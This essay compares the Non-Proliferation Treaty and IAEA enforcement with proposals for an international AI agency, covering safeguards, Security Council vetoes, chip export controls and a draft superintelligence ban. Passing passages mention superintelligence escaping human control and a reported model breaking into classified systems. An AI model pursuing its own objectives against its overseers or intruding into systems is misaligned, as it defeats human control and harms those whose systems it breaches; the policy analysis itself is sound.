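# The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model for international AI governance, and the limits of its enforcement

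## What the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires and who can act on a breach

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is a 1968 international agreement under which five states keep nuclear weapons for now and all other parties renounce them. It entered into force in 1970, and nearly every state belongs to it, though India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, check that the parties without nuclear weapons do not turn civilian nuclear material into bombs.

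Many proposals for international control of advanced artificial intelligence take this arrangement as their model. Their supporters want an AI agency, an international body that would inspect or license advanced AI, which they often call an "IAEA for AI". Some critics answer that rules for uranium do not fit software and chips. Others expect governments to keep AI under national control and think they should. Much of the dispute depends on what states promised each other in 1968 and what happens once an inspector finds that one has broken its promise.

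### The bargain in the treaty

*Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), has eleven articles. A party's obligations depend on whether Article IX classes it as a nuclear-weapon state, meaning one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five that qualify are the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. A later test cannot move a state into that class, so India, which first tested a device in 1974, could join only by giving up its weapons. The same five states hold the permanent seats on the UN Security Council, which matters when a party breaches the treaty.

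Article I bars the weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and from helping non-weapon states make them. Article II bars non-weapon states from accepting nuclear weapons, building them, or seeking help to build them. Neither article limits the size of the five weapon states' arsenals.

Article III requires each non-weapon state to conclude an agreement with the IAEA and accept safeguards, which are the accounting, cameras, seals and inspections the Agency uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Safeguards apply to all "source or special fissionable material" in the state's peaceful nuclear activities, whether inside or outside a plant. Source material is mainly natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium. Special fissionable material means plutonium-239, uranium-233 and enriched uranium, which has a higher share of the isotopes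 that readily sustain a chain reaction than natural uranium does. No state can build a nuclear bomb without some special fissionable material, so inspectors have a small number of substances to measure.

Article III also restricts exports. No party, including the weapon states, may supply nuclear material or specially designed equipment to a non-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless safeguards cover the material. Exporting governments later agreed on shared lists and conditions in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Article III does not require the weapon states to accept safeguards. All five have voluntarily offered some of their sites, but the Agency inspects only a selection, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International in its account of the inspectors' findings.

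The non-weapon states renounced nuclear weapons in return for a promise about civilian technology. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and commits them to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. A well-known weakness of the treaty is that the same centrifuges can produce both uranium for power reactors, which usually contains a few per cent of the isotope uranium-235, and uranium for weapons, which contains about 90 per cent. A state can therefore lawfully build an enrichment plant under inspection and shorten its breakout time, which is the time it would need to obtain what the agreement forbids after deciding to break it.

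Under Article VI, every party undertakes to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. This is the promise that non-weapon states most often accuse the five weapon states of neglecting. The article sets no deadline and no standard for judging whether a state has failed to meet the obligation. The non-weapon states cannot easily tighten it, because an amendment under Article VIII needs a majority of all parties, including all five weapon states and every party that sits on the IAEA's Board of Governors at the time.

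Article X allows any party to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and explain which events it means. The withdrawing state makes this judgement itself, and the treaty gives nobody the power to reject its explanation. Nor does the treaty oblige the state to return equipment and material it acquired as a member. For these reasons, North Korea's announcement of withdrawal in 2003 raised legal as well as military concerns. The parties did not change the right to withdraw when they decided on 11 May 1995 to extend the treaty indefinitely after its first twenty-five years.

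None of the treaty's eleven articles sets a penalty for a breach, such as a fine, a trade measure or a loss of rights, and none establishes a court or a secretariat. The treaty provides for inspections, but the consequences of a breach are set out in two older documents, the Statute of the IAEA and the Charter of the United Nations.

### An agency older than its main task

The Statute of the IAEA opened for signature on 26 October 1956, and the Agency began work in 1957, eleven years before states signed the NPT. In 1946 the United States had proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put the most dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, but the plan failed. The Agency's founders were less ambitious, and their stated purpose was to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity. Much of the Statute deals with fissionable material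 that members could deposit with the Agency, which would store it, guard it against theft and seizure, and release it for projects that its Board had approved.

Safeguards were the condition on this help. A state that received material or equipment through the Agency had to promise not to use it for any military purpose, and inspectors would check that it kept the promise. Outside its own projects, the Agency could apply safeguards only where states asked it to. Article III of the NPT made safeguards mandatory for every non-weapon state that joined, and extended them from particular shipments to all the nuclear material in the state's peaceful programme.

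Inspectors have strong rights on paper. Article XII of the Statute gives them access "at all times to all places and data", and to any person whose work involves the items under safeguards. The state may send officials to accompany them, as long as the officials do not delay them. But the Agency must consult the state before choosing inspectors, its activities must respect "the sovereign rights of States", and the right of access covers only what the Statute or an agreement places under safeguards. In practice, inspectors spent their time for decades at sites that governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991 exposed Iraq's secret weapons programme, the Agency and its members designed the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, including to undeclared sites.

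Because states can decline the protocol, the Agency knows much more about some countries than about others. Its most demanding finding, the "broader conclusion", is that all nuclear material in a state remained in peaceful activities, which means that inspectors also saw no sign of undeclared material. According to a European Union statement to the Board in June 2026, published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, the Agency had drawn this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63 with the protocol in force. Some states with little or no nuclear material still use the original form of the small quantities protocol, an outdated simplified agreement that restricts verification so much that the Agency no longer draws any safeguards conclusion about them.

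The operation is modest for a task that covers most of the world. In 2025 the Agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, which show whether someone has opened a container or moved equipment. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) took these figures from a video that the Agency showed at a conference in Vienna. Inspectors also collected nearly 1,000 samples, and the Agency acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. In 2024, by its own count, the IAEA carried out verifications at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

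*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* sets the IAEA's regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, within total resources of €759 million. The money pays for work on nuclear safety, medicine and technical aid as well as inspection. The plan allows for no nominal growth, even though demand for the Agency's services is rising. In its accounts for 2024, the IAEA reported total expenses of €747.8 million. Salaries and benefits rose by €50.5 million, or 14.6 per cent, which implies that they came to roughly €396 million, a little over half of the total.

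### From an inspector's report to the Security Council

Article XII.C of the Statute requires inspectors to report any violation they find to the Director General, the Agency's chief official, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors.

The Board consists of 35 of the Agency's member states, which numbered 180 in September 2025 (IAEA, 2025). The full membership elects 22 of them by region, and the outgoing Board designates the other 13 from among the states with the most advanced nuclear technology. Board members are governments with their own interests, allies and suppliers, and the Statute does not bar a state under suspicion from holding a seat. No member has a veto, and the Board decides by a simple majority of those present and voting, except on the size of the budget and any other matters it reserves for a two-thirds vote.

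The Board's delegates vote on whether the facts supplied by inspectors amount to non-compliance. Strictly speaking, the finding concerns the state's safeguards agreement with the Agency. A state can breach that agreement by concealing material or refusing access. The Board can therefore act without proof that the state is building a bomb, for example when inspectors cannot account for some uranium.

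After finding non-compliance, the Board must call on the state to remedy it "forthwith". It must also report the non-compliance to all members of the Agency, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The Statute sets no deadline for that report, so the Board can use the time for diplomacy. In Iran's case, the Board made the finding on 12 June 2025 (The Express Tribune, 2026) but did not vote to report it to the Security Council until September 2026, about fifteen months later.

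The Agency can impose some sanctions itself. If a state fails to take full corrective action within a reasonable time, the Board may cut or suspend assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment. The General Conference, in which every member has a vote, may suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds majority if the Board recommends it. These measures suited the Agency as it was conceived in 1956, as a bank supplying nuclear materials to states that needed them. They put little pressure on a state that built its plants with its own engineers or bought parts on the black market, because it has little Agency assistance to lose.

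Stronger measures have to come from the Security Council, whose fifteen members include the permanent five. The Council's powers to compel states are set out in Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to the peace. Under Article 39, the Council must first determine that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. The Board's finding does not settle that question, and the Council is free to do nothing. If the Council does find one of these, Article 41 allows it to order measures short of force, such as a full or partial halt to trade, transport and communications, or the breaking of diplomatic relations. Article 42 allows action "by air, sea, or land forces" if the Council considers that those measures would be inadequate or have proved so. UN members have a legal duty to carry out the Council's binding decisions.

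Under Article 27 of the Charter, however, a decision of this kind needs nine votes and fails if any permanent member votes against it. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Board's vote on Iran was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions. Russia and China were two of the three opponents and lost, but either of them alone could block sanctions in the Council. A weapon state could also use its veto to protect itself, or any state it chooses to shelter.

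### The missing police power

Police power, in the sense relevant to treaties, is standing authority to compel, backed by force. "Standing" means the authority exists before the offence and needs no new political bargain each time. For example, a city can use this power if it learns that a factory is storing explosives illegally. Its inspectors can obtain a warrant and enter against the owner's will. An independent judge decides whether the owner broke the law, a statute sets the range of penalties, and officers already employed carry out the judge's order.

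Nuclear inspectors have a legal right to enter, but if a government refuses them entry, they can only report it. The IAEA Board of Governors and then the UN Security Council decide how to respond. The members of both bodies are governments, which vote according to their own interests. No rule ties a given violation to a given penalty, so two states that did much the same thing may be treated very differently. The Council also has no officers of its own to enforce sanctions, so it relies on national customs services, banks and coastguards, some of which apply them more strictly than others.

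The Charter was meant to give the Council troops on call. Under Article 43, all members undertook to make armed forces, assistance and rights of passage available to it. Special agreements would set the terms, including the number of troops, their readiness and their general location, and negotiations were to start "as soon as possible". Article 45 adds that members should keep national air force contingents ready for urgent action. The Military Staff Committee, made up of the chiefs of staff of the five permanent members or their representatives, was to give the forces strategic direction.

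States never concluded the agreements. The UN's guide to the Council's practice, *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace*, acknowledges that the UN has no armed forces at its disposal and that no state has to provide troops in a particular situation. The Council can only authorise others to fight, usually a coalition, a regional organisation or a peacekeeping operation, and the UN must negotiate for contingents every time. The Military Staff Committee still meets regularly but has had little practical significance.

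Troops under Article 43 would have filled only part of the gap, because the Security Council could still have deployed them only if all five permanent members agreed or abstained. The Council has legal authority to compel states, but unlike a police service, it has no forces of its own and is not independent of its most powerful members.

Enforcement, in the broad sense of making a violator stop or penalising it if it doesn't, can still come from governments that act without the Council. They can refuse to trade, withdraw aid, freeze assets or, in the extreme case, bomb a facility. The Charter limits that last option. Article 51 preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and states and lawyers disagree about whether an unfinished weapons programme can ever count as an armed attack.

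### Frontier models, compute and open weights

An AI agency would have to apply some version of this system to something very different from nuclear material. A modern AI model is physically a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers by training, in which a computer runs enormous amounts of data through the model and adjusts the numbers step by step until the output improves. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Unlike the category of plutonium, this one changes over time, and a model that belongs to it one year can look ordinary the next.

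Training a frontier AI model takes a great deal of compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply. Compute is usually measured in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. If a developer runs 10,000 chips for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), and each chip achieves 40 per cent of its maximum rate of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, the run uses about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Running a finished model also takes compute, but a single copy needs only a small fraction of the hardware used to train it.

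Some developers keep their model's weights (its trained parameters) secret and let customers use the model over the internet, which allows the developer to refuse certain requests or close an account. Others release open-weight models by publishing the weights, which anyone with suitable hardware can copy, run and retrain for new purposes. Publication is hard to reverse because the developer cannot recall the copies.

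People who want international rules for AI have different fears. Many think first of misuse, such as a model that helps a small group design a biological weapon or break into a power grid's computers. Others worry that developers will lose control of systems that pursue their own goals, especially if someone builds a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Others fear an arms race, in which governments rush AI into weapons and military planning because they expect their rivals to do so. Experts disagree widely about how likely the worst of these outcomes are. The case for making the rules international rests on a simpler point. A model from one country can do damage in another, so a government that restrains only its own companies is still exposed to everyone else's and risks falling behind. Non-weapon states faced a similar calculation in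 1968. Giving up the bomb was much safer for a country if its neighbours also gave it up and let inspectors verify that they had.

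## The case for an AI agency modelled on the treaty and its inspectors

Supporters of an AI agency argue that rival governments need a way to trust each other. Two governments may both want to slow down because they believe a race to build ever more powerful AI could end badly for everyone, but neither will do so if it suspects the other will carry on in secret. A neutral inspectorate could show each government that the others are keeping their word. Supporters add that most states joined the NPT voluntarily, because it made them safer and brought them help with nuclear power and medicine.

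Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who head Anthropic and Google DeepMind, both said in 2026 that a slower pace of AI development would be safer but that they could not slow down unilaterally, according to Semafor's *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race*.

### When inspection makes restraint worthwhile

A simple calculation shows how inspectors could help. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 10, a race at 4, and holding back while its rival cheats at −10. If it thinks the rival will comply with probability *p*, the expected value of holding back is 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*). This is greater than 4 only if *p* is above 0.7, and few governments trust an adversary that much. Inspectors can raise *p*, because a rival that expects to be caught has less reason to cheat. They can also make cheating less harmful to the other side by giving it early warning and time to respond. If early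 warning raises the worst outcome from −10 to 0, holding back is better than racing whenever *p* is above 0.4.

The numbers are invented, but the view they illustrate depends on each government preferring mutual restraint to the race. A government that expects to win, and values winning at more than 10, will not hold back, however thorough the inspections.

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, defends that assumption in a June 2026 essay for the online magazine Persuasion. He argues that people control nuclear weapons, whereas a superintelligence would pursue its own objectives and could overpower any state's security forces. He concludes that no country has an interest in building one or in anyone else building one. If he is right, AI offers a firmer basis for agreement than nuclear weapons did, because the winner of the race would lose control along with everyone else.

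Governments would have to believe this before they acted on it, and no AI disaster has yet convinced them as Hiroshima did with nuclear weapons. In CyberScoop's 2023 article *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who then sat on OpenAI's board, summed up the supporters' request: "Do we have to wait? Can we not skip that step?" Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks that shared testing can partly replace a disaster as a way to persuade governments. He argues that they already agree frontier AI could threaten national security, and that independent tests would show how much a given model helps someone build a biological weapon or break into a network.

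Some of that evidence has since appeared. In Persuasion, Miotti quotes General Joshua Rudd, head of the US National Security Agency, as confirming that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Washington responded with voluntary reviews of models before release and with export controls. But a government that fears a rival's cyberweapon, rather than losing control of AI, may decide to build a better weapon, and the calculation above then favours racing.

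Supporters also appeal to history. Writing in July 2026 for PassBlue, a news site that covers the United Nations, former UN Development Programme official Gabriel Accascina says that in 1953 the concentration of nuclear capability in Washington and Moscow seemed to rule out any arrangement. Four years later the IAEA was operating, he argues, because both sides had concluded that "mutual visibility was preferable to mutual opacity". He thinks the United States and China, which now dominate frontier AI and show little interest in outside inspectors, could reach the same conclusion.

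The record supports him only in part. The IAEA never gave either superpower a view of the other's arsenal. When the two governments agreed to limit their own weapons in the early 1970s, as Belfield recounts, they checked on each other with satellites, overflights, seismographs and spies, because Moscow had long objected to inspectors on its soil. The Agency reassured both of them about third countries, and reassured those countries about their neighbours. To restrain the United States and China, an AI agency would have to let each check on the other, which the IAEA never did for the superpowers.

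### From OpenAI's proposal to the plans of 2026

The best-known proposal for an AI agency is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of the company, wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. Any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, would come under an international authority. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, restrict how widely they deployed a model, and set the level of security around it.

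The three men wanted the agency to concentrate on risks to human existence and leave each country to decide what an AI may say. They would exempt companies and open-source projects below the threshold from licensing and audits. They suggested that companies could begin by adopting parts of the regime voluntarily, and individual countries could then put it into law. OpenAI also raised the possibility of an annual limit on the growth of frontier AI capability. It did not propose stopping superintelligence altogether, because its leaders thought the benefits were too large and that stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, which might still fail.

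António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, soon backed the idea of an agency, CyberScoop reported. Altman returned to it repeatedly in 2026. He told the AI Impact Summit that the world may need a body like the IAEA, with "the ability to rapidly respond" to changing circumstances, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). In May, hours before Donald Trump met Xi Jinping, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company would support a body led by the United States with China as a member, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026).

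In June, Altman and his colleague Jakub Pachocki set out the company's plans in OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit*. They wanted an international organisation that could help the world take coordinated action, including "slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety research and society's defences could keep pace. This goes well beyond the nuclear model, since the IAEA cannot slow down a country's reactor programme and the NPT does not limit the size of the weapon states' arsenals. The closest nuclear precedents for a coordinated slowdown are the arms-control treaties between Washington and Moscow.

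AI executives discussed a forum on global standards with heads of state at the G7 summit on 17 June. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) credited the idea to Sam Altman. He developed it two weeks later in the *Financial Times*. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) summarised his plan for a "US-led international forum" that would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and supply the technology to countries and companies that follow the rules. He named the IAEA, aviation safety rules and international financial standards as models.

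Inspection had been central to the 2023 proposal, but the emphasis had since shifted towards American leadership. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, presented laws passed in California, New York and Illinois as groundwork for a "US-led global framework".

OpenAI has a large commercial stake in the proposed body. Semafor reported that the company announced its filing for a stock-market listing as it called for the body's creation. An international seal of approval could reassure investors and add to smaller rivals' costs. That does not refute the argument, but it means that support from people with no AI to sell carries more weight. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) wrote in September, in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, that the world had governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same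 for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to head the organisation that verifies the ban on chemical weapons. Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries have also proposed an international agency to oversee frontier AI, along with compulsory risk assessments before a model's release and independent evaluations, according to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*.

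People who cite the IAEA as a model can have very different institutions in mind. Some want inspectors to check that developers meet safety standards. Others want a bargain like the NPT's, in which states accept restraint in return for benefits. A smaller group wants a ban on superintelligence.

### An inspectorate for safety standards

Belfield's proposal for an inspectorate is more detailed than OpenAI's. His International AI Agency would write safety standards, monitor whether developers meet them, and promote research and access, but it would not try to prevent frontier development. He borrows this "dual mandate", to spread a technology while keeping it safe, from the IAEA's Statute.

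The agency would grow in stages. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, would first pool their results and agree on methods. Its staff could then check whether companies had published the safety policies they promised and were following them. After that, the agency would add remote monitoring, using cryptographic techniques that show how chips are being used without revealing the content of the work.

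Visits to data centres come last in Belfield's plan. Inspectors would visit only the largest sites, and perhaps examine only randomly chosen chips, to look for tampering with the monitoring equipment. There is a precedent for this caution, since the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because it feared for its trade secrets. Belfield also points out that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that states agreed on its model for fuller inspections only in the early 1970s. That history is less reassuring for AI, because developers would release many generations of models in that time.

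An agency can inspect companies or governments. A team led by the political scientist Robert Trager proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions, modelled on the bodies that oversee civil aviation and shipping. Belfield's agency would inspect individual firms and data centres, as the IAEA inspects plants, although he regards the difference as one of degree. Certifying jurisdictions intrudes less on companies, but it leaves more of the policing to governments that may favour those companies.

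Accascina would begin with a much smaller step, a permanent UN unit that evaluates AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already test frontier models under voluntary agreements with the main laboratories, and he asks why the other 191 UN member states should not have the same safety assurance. He says the UN's own work on AI has dealt with the technology's uses and social effects but not with the laboratories where companies develop it. The UN would assemble the small unit from existing resources, such as its International Computing Centre, and invite the laboratories to give it the same terms they give the British and American institutes. Companies would gain a credential that is recognised in more countries, and some protection from conflicting national rules.

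A UN unit that runs voluntary tests is the easiest proposal to carry out and also the weakest. It would be roughly in the IAEA's position before the NPT made safeguards compulsory, because a company that disliked its results could decline the next test. By contrast, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention the strongest models for AI because both combine legal obligations with technical inspection and international oversight.

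### Restraint in return for benefits

Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the philanthropic adviser Longview, told CyberScoop that most governments value the IAEA for the help it offers: "They're in it for the carrots." Delegates go to Vienna for help with needs ranging from radiotherapy to power plants. In the same article, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, sketched a similar exchange for AI. Governments would control where advanced chips go and license the data centres that train models. Countries that accepted the rules would get easier access to very capable models for purposes such as scientific research, but not for making biological weapons.

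Two academic proposals develop the exchange. Hatz (2025) describes both in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" takes its name from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. Countries that joined Chips for Peace would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and jointly restrict the supply of essential inputs, above all chips, to countries that did not join. Nicholas Emery-Xu and colleagues propose an "NPT+", which would let advanced AI spread to a limited extent, with norms on its use and arrangements for sharing the benefits. Hatz places NPT+ among proposals that may depend less on highly invasive monitoring.

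Belfield follows the text of the NPT more closely and adapts the export rule in Article III to chips. His Secure Chips Agreement would forbid parties from exporting large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that had not met his agency's standards. A state that failed could qualify later by correcting its shortcomings. He sees this as an extension of the American-led controls on chip exports that began in October 2022. The agreement could start with only a few parties, because companies in a handful of allied countries make the chips and the machines that produce them.

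Belfield argues that states have several reasons to join. A government that regulates its own developers will not want a "compute haven" elsewhere to undercut its rules, as tax havens undercut its revenue. It may also fear damage from an unsafe system built abroad. Once the agreement is working, even a reluctant government will want to keep buying chips. This incentive should last longer than its nuclear equivalent, because a reactor runs for decades, whereas advanced chips fall behind within a few years, so a country has to stay in good standing to keep up.

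Robichaud himself doubted that the treaty's incentives would work for AI. A poor country could not buy a nuclear industry ready-made, but in 2023 companies were selling access to their models around the world, and he saw no clear market failure for an agency to correct. Events in 2026 weaken that objection. An American order restricting foreign access forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models in June, SiliconANGLE reported. Washington then cleared the most capable one for about a hundred American institutions, according to Accascina. Guaranteed access is more valuable when a foreign government can suddenly cut it off. But the United States can grant or withhold access without a treaty, as it did in this case, so it would need a reason to bind itself.

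Belfield concedes other weaknesses. Restrictions encourage smuggling, and they give excluded countries a reason to build their own chips or find ways to train models with fewer chips. The agreement would also divide states into those that may hold a dangerous capability and those that may not, which is an old complaint against the NPT. He expects large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent it. China might see the agreement as another hostile act, but he replies that the current controls shut China out, while his agreement would offer it a way back in.

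### A ban on superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, wants states to ban it. Its researchers set out a possible ban in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, though they stress that they are not policymakers and that their numbers are guesses. Parties would promise not to build superintelligence and to prevent anyone within their borders from building it. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody knows how much further progress would produce such a system, parties would also ban training runs above a compute threshold and keep large clusters of AI chips at declared, monitored sites.

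The draft treats any unauthorised development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove what a developer intended. The IAEA's Board likewise needs no proof of a bomb programme.

AI has no counterpart to the IAEA, so *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would create an International Superintelligence Agency. All parties would sit in its conference, and a technical secretariat would do the daily work. Its 15-member Executive Council would have five seats reserved for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten filled by election. Each member would have one vote, and most decisions, including approval of a "challenge inspection", would need a simple majority, so no permanent member could block an inspection alone.

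The agency could also change its own rules quickly, whereas amending the NPT is far harder. If delay posed a security risk, the agency's Director-General could change the compute thresholds immediately for thirty days, after which the Council would have to approve the change. The faster process suits AI because its methods change from year to year, while plutonium stays the same.

MIRI's researchers also see a warning in the NPT's record. They write that the treaty probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but that India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and built weapons. The world has survived this, but the researchers compare a single superintelligence held by an outsider to a mass thermonuclear exchange. Their proposed agreement therefore lets only parties own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and it provides for "Protective Actions".

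In his Persuasion essay, Miotti calls for the same ban with far fewer institutions. He wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and then negotiate an international prohibition under a "trust but verify" regime, but he names no agency to verify compliance. For verification, he relies on the size of the industry, whose data centres are visible in satellite images and whose chips come from very few firms. He argues that governments must act soon because better algorithms and smaller hardware could make monitoring impossible within a few years. Three months later, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments not to wait for another warning shot.

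He argues that rivals can cooperate, noting that people also thought non-proliferation was hopeless, yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This is weak evidence for a ban, because the NPT restricts who may acquire nuclear weapons, their non-use is also partly due to deterrence and luck, and the weapon states kept their arsenals throughout. A closer precedent would be leading powers giving up a technology they thought decisive. Trager told CyberScoop that there is no historical example of major powers agreeing to limit a technology they considered very important to their security and for which they had no military substitute. Supporters of a ban can answer that an AI nobody controls is not a military asset. Their case therefore depends on convincing defence ministries of this, which is harder than convincing them that AI is powerful.

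### Counterparts to the treaty's main elements

The proposals copy some parts of the nuclear system much more readily than others.

| Element of the nuclear system | Counterparts in the AI proposals | Proposals with none |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes of party | NPT+: limited spread of advanced AI, as Hatz describes it. Belfield: states that meet the standards may import advanced chips in quantity, and others may not. MIRI's draft: one ban for all parties, but fixed Council seats for five. | OpenAI (2023); Accascina; Miotti in Persuasion |
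| Safeguards | OpenAI (2023): inspections, audits and compliance tests. Accascina: voluntary model tests by a UN unit. Belfield: remote monitoring, later data-centre audits. MIRI's draft: monitored chip sites and challenge inspections. | Miotti in Persuasion wants verification but names no inspectorate |
| Shared benefits | Chips for Peace and NPT+: benefit-sharing among the core terms. Belfield: help with skills and computing infrastructure. MIRI's draft: voluntary funds for beneficial uses of safe AI. | OpenAI (2023); Accascina, who would share safety assurance only; Miotti in Persuasion |
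| Withdrawal | Belfield and MIRI's draft: states outside the agreement lose access to advanced AI chips. | OpenAI (2023); Accascina; Miotti in Persuasion |
| Referral of breaches | Belfield: exporting states refuse chips to a state that fails the agency's standards. MIRI's draft: the Executive Council reports compliance matters to the conference of all parties. | OpenAI (2023); Accascina; Miotti in Persuasion |

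Nearly all the proposals plan for verification, but many lack terms for a state that leaves the agreement or breaks it. It is understandable that short essays omit legal clauses, but the omission affects the argument from mutual assurance, because a government that accepts limits needs to know what its rival could keep after quitting. Belfield's scheme does somewhat better than the NPT on this point, because a state that left would stop receiving new chips and slowly fall behind. But it could still use the chips it already had, and a few months of unsupervised training might be all it wanted.

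### Neutrality and American leadership

The argument for an agency is also about who has the right to decide. AI models affect people in every country, but the companies that build the most capable ones answer to very few governments. Accascina writes that when the US government suspended Anthropic's model and then released it to selected American institutions, one national government decided which populations would have it, and European officials publicly complained about their dependence. He expects such arrangements to become entrenched, because officials find it easier to extend an existing deal than to replace it with a multilateral one. An international body would at least give a vote to the countries that bear the risks.

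Legitimacy also has a practical benefit, because states are more likely to accept inspectors they do not see as agents of a rival. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, which proposed international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American nuclear dominance. Hatz reports that Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, take this as a warning that rivals will see little fairness in an AI proposal that locks in one country's lead.

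That warning applies to several of the plans. Altman's forum would be "US-led", and so would the body that Lehane described, even with China as a member. Belfield doubts that China would take part, because of its objections to the chip controls, Western worries about espionage and the general hostility between China and the United States. He thinks an agency of American allies is more likely. Such an agency could still set high standards and keep dangerous systems out of many hands, but it could not give the United States and China the assurance about each other that the argument began with.

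According to the RAND researchers, the superpowers eventually agreed on the NPT because by the 1960s each could destroy the other, and both gained from stopping further countries from acquiring the bomb. The researchers expect no similar agreement on AI until the major powers share an understanding of what a stable balance would look like and what they would gain from restraint. If that is right, the United States and China may find it easier to keep the most dangerous AI from everyone else than to limit their own.

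## The case that nuclear rules do not fit AI

Keeping the most dangerous AI from everyone else would require something that governments can withhold. Some critics doubt that AI involves any such thing, and think the nuclear model fails for other reasons too. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology make the case most directly in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers.

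Critics of the nuclear model argue that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, that it needs no input as easy to withhold as enriched uranium or plutonium, and that its strategic value grows gradually, whereas a nuclear weapon provides its value at once. Each of these differences would weaken a separate part of the NPT if states tried to apply it to AI.

### One technology with many uses

Inspectors can police the NPT's division between peaceful and military work because weapons require particular steps. Klyman and Piliero note in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) that a power station can run without anyone enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing used fuel to extract plutonium. The United States therefore seeks nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, under which their governments receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich uranium.

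AI has no such step between peaceful and harmful use. Software that finds security flaws for a bank's engineers can find the same flaws for a thief. Nuclear safeguards can detect diverted material, but someone can turn an AI model to a harmful purpose by typing a different request, without moving any material that inspectors could track.

AI's many uses also mean that countries have more to lose by limiting it. Horowitz and Kahn point out that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI applies to almost every industry. A country that renounced the bomb could still get most of nuclear technology's economic benefits, but one that accepted a cap on AI might also lose better medicines and faster growth.

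Civilian and military nuclear technology are less cleanly divided than this argument suggests. France reprocesses used fuel commercially, and centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactors or weapons. Most plans for an AI agency would also set a capability threshold and leave the AI below it alone, so inspectors would not have to judge every use. But companies and scientists most want the models above the threshold, so the conflict with peaceful use remains.

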